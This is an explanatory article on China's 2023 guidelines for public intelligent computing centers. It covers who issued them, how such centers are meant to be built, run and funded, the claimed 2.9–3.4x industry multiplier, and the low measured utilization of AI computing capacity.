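# China's 2023 Guidelines on Intelligent Computing Centers

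## What the guidelines are and who issued them

The *Intelligent Computing Center Innovation and Development Guidelines* (智能计算中心创新发展指南) is a Chinese policy document from early 2023 that argued Chinese cities should build public computing centers for artificial intelligence. Accounts usually attribute it to the State Information Center, a research and information body under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and Inspur, a server maker. Over 30 cities, most of them in the east, were already building or planning such centers, according to *Intelligent computing a new engine driving China's digital economy* (Gu, 2023), an article published that February in the newspaper People's Daily.

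### What an intelligent computing center is

The standard definition of an intelligent computing center comes from an earlier document, the State Information Center's *智能计算中心规划建设指南* (Intelligent Computing Center Planning and Construction Guide, 2020). The 2020 guide defines such a center as public infrastructure that uses an AI-specific computing architecture to provide computing power, data and algorithms as services. It adds that the center produces, aggregates, schedules and releases computing power. Servers produce the computing power using ordinary processors paired with accelerator chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The guide estimates that these chips are 10 to 100 times faster than a general processor at the matrix arithmetic that deep learning needs. Fast networks and storage join the servers into one cluster, and scheduling software divides the cluster into standard portions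 and allocates them to users. Release, the vaguest of the four terms, covers the tools and ready-made models that customers use to turn rented capacity into a working application, such as a camera system that spots faulty parts in a factory.

For cities, the most important word in the definition is "public." The guidelines aim to make computing a basic service like water or electricity, open to government departments, companies and research institutes. The definition also includes the benefits a center is meant to bring: promoting the AI industry, the use of AI in other industries, and smarter government. On a strict reading, a facility full of expensive chips would not qualify if nobody in the city used it.

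The 2020 guide contains a comparison of the new centers with two older kinds, which the table below condenses.

| | Supercomputing center | Cloud data center | Intelligent computing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support researchers and scientific computing | Cut users' costs or raise their profits | Develop the AI industry and bring AI into other industries and government |
| Typical work | Basic science, simulation, weather, life sciences | Business and government software of many kinds | Language processing, autonomous driving, smart manufacturing, flood control |
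| Technical standards | Several competing approaches, hard to interconnect | Uneven standards, duplicated construction, walls between providers | Unified, open and interoperable |

The last row is a little unfair because it compares faults listed for the older kinds with intentions listed for the new kind. According to the document, the new concept was only eight months old.

Later definitions are looser. *名词解释* (2024), a glossary of infrastructure terms, keeps the three services and most of the 2020 wording but leaves out "public". The Beijing city government's glossary, also titled *名词解释*, describes only the hardware, which is clusters of servers with GPUs or similar chips that supply computing power for AI. That description also covers companies' private clusters, which can be far bigger. Gu listed a new center in the eastern city of Ningbo with 100 PFLOPS of capacity and one in Hebei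 province, part of an Alibaba Cloud project, with 12 EFLOPS, or 120 times as much. National totals for "intelligent computing power" are therefore a poor guide to what cities have built.

### Units and measures

One PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and one EFLOPS is 10^18, which the Beijing glossary equates with the output of about 500,000 mainstream server processors. These figures mean little unless the precision of the numbers being processed is also given. Neural networks can be trained with rough 16-bit numbers ("half precision"), but scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, and the same chip can process far fewer of those a second. *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, the computing plan of the southern city of Shenzhen, therefore sets three separate targets for 2025, whose sum would have no clear meaning: 14 EFLOPS of general capacity at 32 bits, 25 of AI capacity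 at 16 bits and 2 of supercomputing at 64 bits.

A card-hour is one AI chip card available or in use for one hour, so a center with 1,000 cards can offer 24,000 card-hours a day. Rack occupancy (上架率) is the share of a center's racks that hold installed equipment.

The Beijing glossary defines data center "utilization" as rack occupancy, so a rack full of idle servers counts in full. A more useful measure is the share of available computing capacity that customers use, and a center can score high on rack occupancy but low on this measure. Yicai's *《智能计算集群效能指标与测试方法》指导性技术文件发布* (2026) reported that China's standards regulator approved the first unified indicators and test methods for the efficiency of clusters that train and run large AI models only in November 2026.

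### The evidence for the issuer

Neither the full text of the 2023 guidelines nor a notice of their launch is easy to find, unlike the full text of the 2020 guide. The evidence for the usual attribution is therefore circumstantial, but fairly good.

The title page of the 2020 document names the State Information Center's Department of Informatization and Industry Development, and the center and Inspur hold the copyright jointly. On 10 December 2020, the news site Huanqiu announced the release in *《智能计算中心规划建设指南》全文发布* (2020) as a joint publication of that department and Inspur. According to the preface, Inspur proposed the concept of the intelligent computing center in April 2020. On 20 April, the NDRC first defined "new infrastructure", the digital public works it wanted to speed up, and included these centers. The preface doesn't give the day of Inspur's proposal, so it is unclear whether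 it came before or after the NDRC's definition.

In an article of 10 February 2023, Gu quoted Shan Zhiguang, the head of the same department, who expected these centers to become the main producers and suppliers of computing power. Some of the article's figures match those in accounts of the guidelines, including an estimate of how much a city's investment would expand its AI industry. Gu's description of such a center follows the 2020 definition almost phrase by phrase.

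That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2024 glossary follows the same definition and has no visible connection with the guidelines. Gu never mentions the guidelines by name, and the investment estimate has no source beyond "it is estimated". The State Information Center is still the likely issuer, because one of its departments had already published a guide with a very similar title. The head of that department also spoke to the national press on the same subject early in the year the new guidelines appeared, and matching figures were printed beside the quotation. Inspur's role in 2023 is less certain, because the evidence for it is mainly the 2020 partnership, and the center also works with other suppliers. In August 2025, for example, it released a study of regional computing networks that it had led with Huawei.

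### Why some accounts name the industry ministry

Some accounts credit the guidelines to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) or its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). This puts the document under the wrong ministry, but readers could easily confuse it with other publications on computing power. CAICT regularly publishes on the subject, and calculated China's total capacity at 135 EFLOPS in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. In June 2023, Jiao and Di (2023) published *智能计算中心发展态势研究*, a study of intelligent computing centers which argues that they would make AI computing accessible to many more users. That August, CAICT and the equipment vendor H3C published *2023 智能算力发展白皮书* (2023), which defines intelligent computing power, surveys its growth in China and recommends what to do next. Like the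 guidelines, this white paper was written by a state research body and an equipment vendor.

In October 2023, MIIT and five other bodies issued its main document on the subject, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (*算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划*). The other issuers include the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees the internet. The plan covers more than AI centers. It calls for general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity to grow together, along with networks and storage, with market demand steering the growth. An appendix sets numerical targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

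The action plan has an official document number, and lower levels of government respond to it. Shenzhen's own plan opens by citing that number and stating that one of its purposes is to implement the action plan, then sets the city's targets for 2025.

### What authority the guidelines have

The State Information Center is a research body, so its guidelines cannot oblige a city to build anything, and they bring no money or permits. The preface to the 2020 guide describes it only as a reference for localities on building centers in a healthy and orderly way.

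Chinese authorities use words similar to "guidelines" for documents with real force, so a document's name alone does not show whether it has such force. In January 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2025) issued construction guidelines for intelligent computing centers in the city. These guidelines have a document number, and anyone applying to build a center in Shanghai must follow them when preparing the feasibility study and choosing the site, size and technical design.

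The State Information Center has standing because it belongs to the NDRC, which put intelligent computing centers on the list of new infrastructure. A local official who wanted a center could take the definition, the argument and the expected return from a body close to the national planners, which probably carried more weight than a manufacturer's marketing material. It is hard to know how many officials did so.

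Inspur, which makes and sells the AI servers used in these centers, was nonetheless involved, certainly in 2020 and probably in 2023. Wang Laishen, who ran its business in Henan province, described the company in a June 2023 talk, *浪潮信息王来申:创新智算,打开新局* (2023), as a leading global provider of IT infrastructure products and services, and listed intelligent computing centers among its lines of business. The brokerage analysts Liu and Li (2023), in *算力中心铸就大模型时代基座*, ranked Inspur first among China's server makers. They also counted 19 intelligent computing centers that Huawei had helped to build, so Inspur had a strong competitor for this work.

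Inspur's commercial interest is visible in the 2020 guide. The guide calls the AI server the core and foundation of producing computing power, and it recommends that cities hire a leading company under state control to build the center. Inspur was a leading company, whether or not it counted as state-controlled. The definition may still be right, since a server maker knows what goes into an AI cluster. But Inspur helped write the case for buying the kind of product it sells, so the guide's claims about demand or economic return need support from someone who does not sell servers.

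The guidelines are probably not the source of the forecast, credited to them in a secondary account, that China's intelligent computing power will reach about 2,800 EFLOPS by 2028. The five-year forecast from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) that Gu Yekai reported in February 2023 ended in 2027 at the latest. A more likely source is the later series of forecasts that IDC publishes jointly with Inspur. In February 2025, Gu gave that series' figures as 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024 and 1,037.3 for 2025, a rise of 43 percent. Growth of about 39 percent a year after 2025 would bring the total to 2,800 in 2028. Inspur's name is on both the guidelines and the forecasts, which would explain the confusion, though the link remains a guess. The number should not be credited to the guidelines unless it appears in the 2023 text.

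## How the guidelines say a center should be built and run

Most of the known instructions for building and running a center date from 2020. Gu's article, the closest match to the 2023 guidelines, covers what the centers are for but not who should own or run them. The guidelines may have revised the earlier model, but no named report of them describes a change, so the 2020 guide is the best evidence for the design.

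### What the centers are for

The purposes the guide gives for a center follow from the 2020 definition, with added examples. As a public utility, a center should make computing affordable for firms without their own AI servers. It should also help AI companies, including makers of robots, chips, voice systems and self-driving cars. Other industries could use it to inspect factory products, read medical scans or spot crop disease, and governments could use it for traffic management, emergency response and flood control.

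The guide estimates the market for AI products at hundreds of billions of yuan and the market for AI in other industries at around a trillion yuan or more. It gives market forecasts for most of its 11 applications, such as the growth of unstaffed retail in China from 19.7 billion yuan in 2017 to 363.3 billion in 2025, and describes the computing involved in many of them. But it gives no amount of computing power for any application, so a city could not work out from this how large a center to build.

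The guidelines also say a center should pool data from the city's government departments and industries so that customers can train better models. They warn that departments that keep their data to themselves will hold the center back.

Gu's 2023 article emphasizes innovation and growth. It presents the centers as a safe, reusable environment for research, a way to spread newer information technology and a source of new business models, and it barely mentions government services. Its most concrete success stories come from outside city centers. A drug research team at Peking University used Alibaba Cloud's platform, and the self-driving startup Haomo.AI cut its training costs with its own 670-PFLOPS center. For public centers, the article cites only some newly signed projects in Chengdu and more than 850 companies and institutes linked to a center in Tianjin.

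### The four operating steps

**Production** turns electricity, chips and servers into raw computing capacity for preparing data, training models and running finished models (inference). The guide advises centers to support several kinds of accelerator chip. GPUs had the most mature software and dominated training. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, respond quickly and use little power during inference. Application-specific chips (ASICs) do a narrower range of work more efficiently and get cheaper as manufacturers ship more.

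The guide treats cooling and powering servers that contain several accelerators as the main engineering problem. A center can also buy working chips that few customers want, because programs written for GPUs may run badly, or not at all, on other chips. In 2020, the guide pointed buyers to two international benchmarks for comparing hardware, MLPerf and SPEC ML. China did not yet have its own unified methods for testing whole clusters.

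**Aggregation** joins the servers and their storage into a cluster that can work on a single job. During training, each chip typically processes its own share of the data and calculates corrections to the model. The chips then combine their corrections before continuing, so one slow link can hold up the whole cluster. The guide recommends passing the corrections around a ring of chips, which makes good use of the available bandwidth. Storage also has to keep pace, so the guide suggests bundling small files to reduce the number of disk writes and moving rarely used data to a different class of storage.

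Faults matter more as clusters grow. An MIIT campaign to strengthen computing infrastructure includes a list of research tasks with targets for 2026, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*. The list calls for a platform on which 10,000 cards can train a model stably for at least 30 days, with at least 95 percent of that time effective. A cluster of that size has 7.2 million card-hours in 30 days, so it could lose 360,000 of them and still meet the target. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the campaign's notice into English.

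Few city centers need a cluster of that size. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), CAICT's study of what AI computing infrastructure contributes to its users, training a large foundation model from scratch takes about 10,000 high-end cards and capacity in the EFLOPS range. A center with hundreds of PFLOPS can run models, fine-tune them, or train small ones with up to roughly ten billion parameters.

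**Scheduling** divides the cluster's mixed chips into standard portions of capacity and assigns them to jobs. Software hides the differences between chips, so a customer can request an amount of computing without choosing a device. It then places each job in one or more containers, which are isolated software environments that hold everything the program needs. A small job may use part of one chip and a large one may use many, and the system takes the capacity back when the job ends. The center can give each customer a quota, and it can promise more capacity in total than it has, expecting that customers will not all use it at once.

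Generous quotas can leave chips idle while other customers wait, and too much overselling can slow everyone down at busy times. Hiding the differences between chips is probably harder than getting either rule right. The 2020 guide describes it as a normal function of a center, yet a platform that works across several hardware architectures was still a research target for 2026.

The guide covers scheduling within one center, and later plans extend it across many. Before its 2025 construction guide, the Shanghai commission issued a plan to connect at least four facilities to a city platform by the end of 2023 and dispatch at least 1,000 PFLOPS of half-precision capacity through it. The national *算力互联互通行动计划* (Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection) aims to link leading providers' public capacity by 2026 and most of the country's public computing by 2028. Sending jobs to other centers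 could put idle machines to use, but CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on AI computing services, lists mixed hardware across regions, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply and demand as growing constraints.

**Release** combines the allocated capacity with data and algorithms to make something a customer can use, which may be a model file, an interface that programmers can build into their own software, or a finished online service. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow train the model, and other tools then shrink it so that it needs less memory and computation to run.

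More chips cannot fix many of the problems at this stage. According to the guide's chapter on applications, there was a serious shortage of the doctor-labelled scans that medical imaging systems learn from, and farming lacked sensors and common data formats. Customers also need algorithm engineers and people who understand their business, although the guide expressed hope that automated tools would reduce this need. By November 2025, CAICT reported a surge in demand for advanced technical services and singled out centers led by local governments or state investment platforms as having more value to deliver.

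### Who pays, who builds and who bears a loss

A slide version of the guide from the State Information Center (2020) compares four ways to pay for new infrastructure in general.

| Arrangement | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Government investment | Security, control and quick decisions | The public budget carries the full cost, and spending may be inefficient |
| Company builds and runs | Little pressure on the public budget | Weak government control, and a risk that a large company gains a hold over the city |
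| Government buys the service | Low short-term cost and flexibility | Too few good suppliers, and a poor basis for long-term cooperation |
| Public-private partnership | Shared cost and risk, with professional management | Complex contracts and more expensive finance |

According to the slides, public-private partnerships suit projects that have stable long-term demand and get more than 10 percent of their payments from user fees. That threshold is low, since public money could cover most of the rest.

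The guide recommends that intelligent computing centers be government-led, company-built and jointly operated, as Huanqiu summarized it at the launch. The government should be the investor because a center is a public facility and private or foreign owners might gain a monopoly. A leading state-controlled company should build the center and then run it under contract. With the investor's consent, the builder can hand operations to a specialist company, which must also be state-controlled.

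Nothing in the guide sets out who bears the loss if customers do not come, but its three funding models give a fair indication:

- **City funding.** The city pays for the center and owns it, so the city's budget takes the loss.
- **A joint project company.** The city and a company each put in an agreed share, and the city keeps control. The project company raises finance, builds and runs the center, and charges customers. The guide credits this model with moving risk away from the public sector, but a city with the controlling stake would normally still take the largest part of a loss.
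- **A national pilot project.** Central and local government share the construction cost, and a company handles technical operations. Most of the loss would fall on the two levels of government.

The server supplier is in a much safer position because it earns money from the sale whether or not anyone uses the machines. If it also runs the center, it has a strong reason to look for customers only if its fee depends on use, and the guide does not require that. Inspur markets its own computing cloud for many of the uses in the guide, including transport, medical care and emergency response.

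### The Siming center in Xiamen

The Siming Intelligent Computing Center, in a software park in Xiamen, roughly follows the 2020 model. The Fujian Provincial People's Government reported in April 2026 that Siming district's science and technology bureau had developed it with the local branch of China Mobile. China Mobile is a large state-owned company, as the guide advises, but it runs telecom networks and does not specialize in servers.

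The center accounts for over 2,200 of Xiamen's 2,660 PFLOPS of public computing capacity, or about 83 percent. The center's total includes both capacity it built itself and "integrated" resources, which presumably belong to other owners. The provincial report does not give the split, so it is unclear how much hardware the partners paid for.

All four steps are recognizable at the center. GPUs and other accelerator cards produce the computing power, and the center adds outside capacity to its own. A scheduling platform offers models as a service, and a data-processing system helps customers prepare their data. The center has also joined the national computing network. Some of this capacity reaches users through 45 applications in 12 sectors, including healthcare, education and manufacturing. The count doesn't measure usage in card-hours, and an application could be anything from a small trial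 to a heavily used service.

The city and district pay part of companies' computing bills, so public money supports the customers as well as the center. The provincial report does not specify who owns the center, how the partners divide the income or who would cover a shortfall, so it is not clear from the report which of the guide's funding models Siming uses.

Xiamen also helps companies build their own centers. Under a notice on the city's AI subsidies for 2023, the Xiamen data bureau can put a new or expanded center of more than 100 PFLOPS on a list for loans and credit support from a city fund. The builder must be a company registered in Xiamen, with no major safety accident in the past three years and no record of legal violations. It must submit an application form, a construction and investment plan, and proof that it has registered the project. This differs considerably from the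 2020 model, since the company is the investor and the city helps it borrow. The notice sets a minimum size but does not separately require evidence of demand.

### Shanghai's 2025 construction guide

In the notice that introduced its 2025 guide, Shanghai tells applicants to define the center's function and intended customers, in addition to the feasibility study. Applicants must also follow the city's rules for managing a center over its whole life. The guide covers assessment and monitoring.

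The contrast with 2020 is smaller than it first appears, because the 2020 guide also told cities to identify the applications, market area and source of returns before building, to avoid blind investment. It expected demand to be strongest in medium-sized or larger cities with fairly strong economies, and in cities that specialize in AI. It suggested that places with large existing data centers could upgrade those instead of building new ones, and it called for a proper feasibility assessment.

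Under the 2020 model, the city government is usually the main investor and also decides whether there is enough demand, so an official who wants a center may approve their own forecast. Shanghai instead requires the applicant to present a plan to the city, which gives someone else a chance to question it.

The requirement to define customers (服务对象, the people or organizations that a center will serve) is still a fairly weak test. The notice does not require signed orders, so an applicant could list hospitals, universities and carmakers before any of them had agreed to pay.

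## The promised economic return and the 80 percent condition

The economic return that a center's supporters promised also depends on whether it attracts customers. In February 2023, Gu reported an estimate that cities' investment in these centers between 2021 and 2025 could "expand core AI industries by 2.9 to 3.4 times", as long as 80 percent of the computing power was "operational". The article gave no formula or base figure for the estimate.

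### What the multiplier could mean

The sentence can't be literally true for every city, because it would mean that a city's core AI industry grows by about three times its own size. If two cities with AI industries worth 1 billion and 100 billion yuan a year each spent 500 million yuan on identical centers, the centers would add about 3 billion yuan in the first city and 300 billion in the second.

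A more sensible reading, and probably the intended one, is that each yuan of investment is associated with 2.9 to 3.4 yuan of output in core AI industries, though the wording is ambiguous. Both cities would then gain 1.45 to 1.7 billion yuan.

"Output" could still mean revenue or value added. If a chip company sells a chip for 60 yuan to a server maker, which sells the finished server for 100, their combined revenue is 160 yuan, but the server is worth 100. The gain could also be annual or a total for 2021–2025. If 1.5 billion yuan is the five-year total, the gain averages 300 million a year.

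Reported returns may also include sales of equipment to the center itself. In the eastern city of Taizhou, the first phase of a 400-PFLOPS center runs on chips from Cambricon, one of the companies the city has recruited. Zhang Wanli (2026) reported that the city had gathered nearly 40 private computing companies, and that the industry had earned over 2 billion yuan since October 2023. If those earnings include chips sold to the center, part of the investment is being counted as a return.

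### What "80 percent" could mean

Computing power could be "operational" when a server is switched on, or only when somebody is using it. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, listed four measures of utilization besides rack occupancy in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, an analysis of whether China has too much computing power:

- **Power-on rate:** whether the installed equipment keeps running.
- **GPU utilization:** how heavily the running chips are loaded.
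- **Effective training utilization:** how much training a cluster gets done after it loses time to communication, faults and saving its progress.
- **Commercial utilization:** how much of the capacity brings in orders and cash.

The condition makes economic sense only if it refers to capacity that people use, since idle machines do nothing for local AI companies. But the Beijing glossary treats utilization and rack occupancy as the same thing, so an official could easily read the condition as referring to occupied racks. By that measure, the country is fairly close to the target. Liu Hao, a commentator at the state broadcaster CNR, gave the industry ministry's figure for national rack occupancy as 71.4 percent in mid-2026. The measured use of AI computing is far lower.

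Some operators reach about 80 percent. A Shenzhen company that matches chip and server suppliers with customers reported using 78 percent of its resources, according to *算力经济发展研究报告* (CAICT, 2025), a study of the computing economy. Paratera, a large computing platform, told the financial press that it used 90 to 95 percent of its capacity in 2025. *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu that warns of a computing bubble, cites Paratera as an exception among many small centers with little work. Both companies' main business is finding customers, and a city that has just bought its first cluster may have no experience doing that.

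Gu's article doesn't cover what happens below 80 percent. If the benefit fell in proportion to use, a center at 30 percent would bring 1.1 to 1.3 yuan of industry output for each yuan invested. The actual return could be higher if a few research teams did valuable work on a mostly idle cluster, or lower if a center needed a certain number of customers before any companies moved nearby.

### Whether the investment causes the growth

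An intelligent computing center might have caused little of a city's AI output, even if the city's accounts showed three yuan of output for every yuan it had put into the center. Cities with growing AI industries have the most reason to build centers, and the 2020 guide steered centers toward cities with strong economies or an AI specialty. Many AI companies in these cities would have grown anyway, using their own servers or a commercial cloud.

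Companies can also move between cities. Tongxiang, in Zhejiang province, used its computing centers and the publicity from the annual internet conference in Wuzhen to attract companies in smart driving and other fields. CAICT presents this as a success, and it may well be one for Tongxiang, but some of the gain may have come at the expense of other cities. It is also hard to separate the effect of the computing centers from that of the conference. Adding up such gains across 30 cities would overstate the national return on the investment.

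The ratio can also omit benefits outside the AI industry. Zhang Wanli reported that mold makers in Taizhou's Huangyan district had used computing support to cut design time from three days to half a day. That gain is in manufacturing, so it might not be counted in the output of "core AI industries".

Longyou, a county in Zhejiang, got cheaper computing without building a large center. In 2024, a county-owned company began setting up a platform that draws on facilities in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Guangdong and Zhejiang, with more than 100 PFLOPS in total, and bills by the second. CAICT credited the platform with cutting resident companies' computing costs by 25 percent on average and avoiding the uncertainty of a large data center investment. To justify building its own center, a city would need to show benefits that renting could not provide.

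### The best case for wider benefits

The strongest evidence of spillovers, meaning benefits to people and companies outside the computing industry, is CAICT's study of 336 cities from 2017 to 2022. The researchers controlled for population, public revenue and spending, fixed investment, retail sales, farm output, industrial revenue and trade. They found that 1 percent more computing capacity was associated with 0.0426 percent more GDP.

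In a city with a GDP of 100 billion yuan, each extra 1 percent of capacity goes with about 43 million yuan more GDP a year. If the relationship held for larger changes, doubling the city's capacity would go with about 3 percent more GDP. In cities the government had chosen as national data center clusters, each extra 1 percent of capacity went with a further 0.0109 percent of GDP. The study found that this policy effect did not depend on whether a city was in the east, center or west.

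Such an effect is plausible because computing helps companies get value from their data and helps scientists with research, and both can raise productivity. The study is more informative than a ratio of output to investment because it compares many cities over several years and accounts for other differences between them.

The study still falls well short of confirming the multiplier. It relates all computing capacity to GDP, while the multiplier concerns public AI centers and the output of AI companies. Its data end in 2022, before the guidelines and the rush to build for large language models. Growing cities also buy more computing, and the listed controls can't rule out that this explains part of the relationship.

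CAICT concluded that computing in poorer cities did not yet contribute enough to growth to offset its cost. This may be the most important finding for a city official. The researchers expected the contribution to grow as local technology industries matured. That may happen, but a poorer city would have to keep paying in the meantime while its chips aged.

### A worked example: the 1,000-card center

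Guancha and the Huxiu commentary both describe a center of about 1,000 cards with annual operating costs above 30 million yuan. Equipment filled less than 50 percent of its racks, and utilization of the installed servers was below 30 percent. Guancha places the center in an unnamed western city and credits the figures to the newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

Running all day for a year, 1,000 cards provide 8.76 million card-hours. Dividing 30 million yuan by the card-hours that customers use gives the operating cost of each one:

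| Share of the 1,000 cards' capacity in use | Card-hours used a year | Operating cost per used card-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 7.01 million | 4.3 yuan |
| 30 percent | 2.63 million | 11.4 yuan |
| 15 percent | 1.31 million | 22.8 yuan |

The 30 percent row applies if the center has installed all 1,000 cards. If 1,000 is the planned number and only half are in place, customers use about 15 percent of the planned capacity, and the cost doubles. The reports don't make clear which is right.

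Costs were above 30 million yuan and use was below the stated levels, so the real cost per used hour was probably higher than the 30 or 15 percent row shows. But a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one, so raising use to 80 percent would also raise the electricity bill. The gap in cost per used hour between a busy center and a quiet one is therefore somewhat narrower than the table shows.

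The calculation also excludes depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value. Neither account itemizes the 30 million yuan, so that figure may already include some depreciation.

### Break-even and short chip lifetimes

According to the Huxiu commentary, many small and mid-sized operators in western China are below the break-even utilization rate of about 70 percent. The commentary gives no method for that figure, but a center's break-even utilization is its annual cost divided by the revenue it would earn if it sold every card-hour that year.

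Before depreciation, the 1,000-card center would need to charge about 4.9 yuan per card-hour to break even at 70 percent use. At 4 yuan it would need 86 percent use, and at 10 yuan only 34 percent. So 70 percent can't be a general rule, because the break-even rate depends on what each center pays for power and equipment and what it can charge. A center with 75 percent use might also cover its costs but miss the multiplier's 80 percent condition, and a profitable center would not necessarily have expanded the local AI industry.

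Depreciation can greatly change the cost per used card-hour. Suppose the center's equipment cost 100 million yuan. Spreading that over five years adds 2.9 yuan per used card-hour at 80 percent use and 7.6 yuan at 30 percent. Spreading it over two years adds 7.1 and 19 yuan. With 80 percent use and a two-year chip life, the total cost would therefore be 11.4 yuan per used card-hour, the same as the operating cost alone at 30 percent use.

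Two years may be too pessimistic. The commentary reports that Nvidia now releases new chips every 12 months instead of every 18 to 24, and that some experts expect AI equipment to lose its value in under two years. But an older chip still works after a new one appears, and although it has to compete at a lower price, it may be good enough for running trained models. Nvidia's schedule is also an imperfect guide for China, where export controls have pushed many centers toward domestic chips.

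The accounting effect is already visible in some companies. Pingzhi Information, a digital reading company that moved into computing, listed a planned change to its depreciation period among the reasons for its expected 2025 loss. Hu Rong, chair of a state-run data company in Wuhu, warned against speculating on GPUs as if they were houses, because GPUs don't gain value with age.

### How subsidies change who pays

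Some public money helps pay for construction. Hunan province pays 10 percent of the equipment and software costs of projects above 50 PFLOPS, up to 20 million yuan, according to the Huxiu commentary. The owner then has less to recover from customers, but only because taxpayers cover part of the cost. Because the grant grows until these costs reach 200 million yuan, it also rewards the owner for buying more machines, whether or not anyone needs them.

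Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, also helps with running costs. Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026) described subsidies for computing, rewards for electricity use and a 2-billion-yuan industry fund that prioritizes power and computing infrastructure. The fund had already invested 1.085 billion yuan.

Compute vouchers, which are public coupons for computing time, subsidize the customer instead. Hubei issued 50 million yuan of them in 2025, covering 10 percent of what users spent, so the full amount would support 500 million yuan of purchases. Wuhu budgets 100 million yuan a year for vouchers, and Guiyang and the adjoining Gui'an New Area budget 20 million. Lian (2026) reported that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has 50 million yuan for vouchers in a yearly fund of 128 million. In Pinghu, in Zhejiang, the government funds part of the discount, and the computing center and the service provider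 each cut their prices.

Vouchers probably have a better chance than construction grants of helping a center meet the 80 percent condition, because a customer has to use some computing before the money is paid out. Vouchers that bring in new customers also spread the center's fixed costs over more card-hours, but those that go to companies that would have bought the computing anyway only move part of the bill to the public. A 10 percent discount is also small compared with the costs in the worked example, where the public would have to pay about 62 percent of the 11.4 yuan cost of a card-hour to bring the price down to 4.3 yuan.

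Any calculation of the return should include spending on vouchers. If a city invests 500 million yuan in a center and spends another 50 million a year on vouchers for five years, its total outlay is 750 million. With the same gain of 1.45 to 1.7 billion in industry output, the multiplier falls to between 1.9 and 2.3. Gu's article doesn't mention vouchers, so the published range may not account for them.

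Cities also have financial reasons to build centers before they have customers. Guancha points out that a city's investment company can list a center as an asset on its balance sheet, and that the center can attract policy funds and bank credit and help the city recruit businesses. None of this requires high utilization at the start. But the bank loans still have to be repaid, and if the center earns too little, the investment company will need money from elsewhere, most likely the city.

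## How much of the capacity is used, and why so much is idle

None of the named reports on the 2023 guidelines mentions a passage on idle capacity. The closest is the 80 percent condition in Gu's article, which assumes high use without explaining how to reach it. By 2026 several organizations had published national estimates of use, all far below 80 percent. These estimates measure different things, so they support one another less than they seem to.

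### Five measures of one center

A hypothetical building has room for 1,000 cards. The owner has installed 700, a rack occupancy of 70 percent, and keeps 630 of those switched on, a power-on rate of 90 percent. Customers rent 315 cards, half of the ones that are on. The chips on the rented cards are busy 60 percent of the time, and the customers' training gets 40 percent of the arithmetic those chips could perform in theory.

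The owner could truthfully report a utilization rate anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, yet the center does only as much useful work as 126 cards at full speed, in a building meant for 1,000.

Whether a low utilization figure is a bad sign depends on what it measures. CAICT's November 2025 study of AI computing infrastructure rates a cluster as fairly good if its training runs use 40 to 50 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power. By that measure, 35 percent would be passable for a fully booked cluster, but a center that sold only 35 percent of its card-hours would have a serious shortage of customers.

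Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) that a center can install a card and allocate it to a customer who then does nothing productive with it. Zheng would also count the days between signing a contract and running the customer's first stable job.

### What the national estimates measure

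Huxiu's July 2026 bubble commentary treats three estimates as independent evidence that about 70 percent of the capacity is idle.

| Origin | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 36.8 percent in 2025 | Card-hours used (1.4 billion) as a share of card-hours available (3.8 billion) |
| Inspur's AI research institute | About 30 percent | Average use of computing capacity in intelligent computing centers, with no method given |
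| Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud | 30 percent | Chip efficiency (0.6) multiplied by chip load (0.5) |

The CAICT figure is the most useful because it has a clear numerator and denominator. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) repeats it in an article on the contrast between empty and busy centers. Both accounts credit CAICT, but neither names the CAICT publication or lists the centers the figure covers.

The calculation seems to leave out most of China's AI chips. About 434,000 cards running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, but CAICT's study quotes an IDC estimate that more than 2.7 million accelerator cards went to the Chinese market in 2024 alone. The calculation may include only capacity offered to outside customers, which would make it a better guide to public centers than to the private clusters of large technology companies.

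Inspur's estimate is hard to compare with CAICT's because "use" could mean card-hours sold or the load on the chips. Inspur has little to gain from reporting that its customers' machines are idle, so a low number from its institute is more believable. Guancha, citing Reuters' sources, reports a similar range of 20 to 30 percent, but only for some data centers.

Zhang's 30 percent combines an efficiency factor, which describes how fast the chips run, with a load factor, which describes how full they are. Only the load factor resembles CAICT's measure, and at 50 percent it is higher than CAICT's 36.8 percent. The rest of the loss happens on chips that are already working. According to Tencent Cloud, losing 0.1 percent of data packets on the network can cut a training cluster's efficiency by about half. Gaps in a chip's memory can also be too small to fit a new job, and chips wait between the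 two stages of inference.

Under Zhang's formula, a fully loaded center with average efficiency would score 60 percent, so it could sell every card-hour and still appear to miss the 80 percent condition.

Some public centers are busier than the averages. CAICT reports that a center in Ningbo, probably the one Gu listed in 2023, has used over 80 percent of its computing power since it opened in January 2023 and has more than 40 organizations as users. A county center in Lichuan, Hubei, passed an 80 percent "fill rate" within three months. CAICT presents both as success stories, so they show what a local center can achieve but not what is typical.

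The 2025 figures may already be out of date. China had 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). By the end of September 2026 it had 2,592 EFLOPS, 63 percent more, according to MIIT figures reported in Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026).

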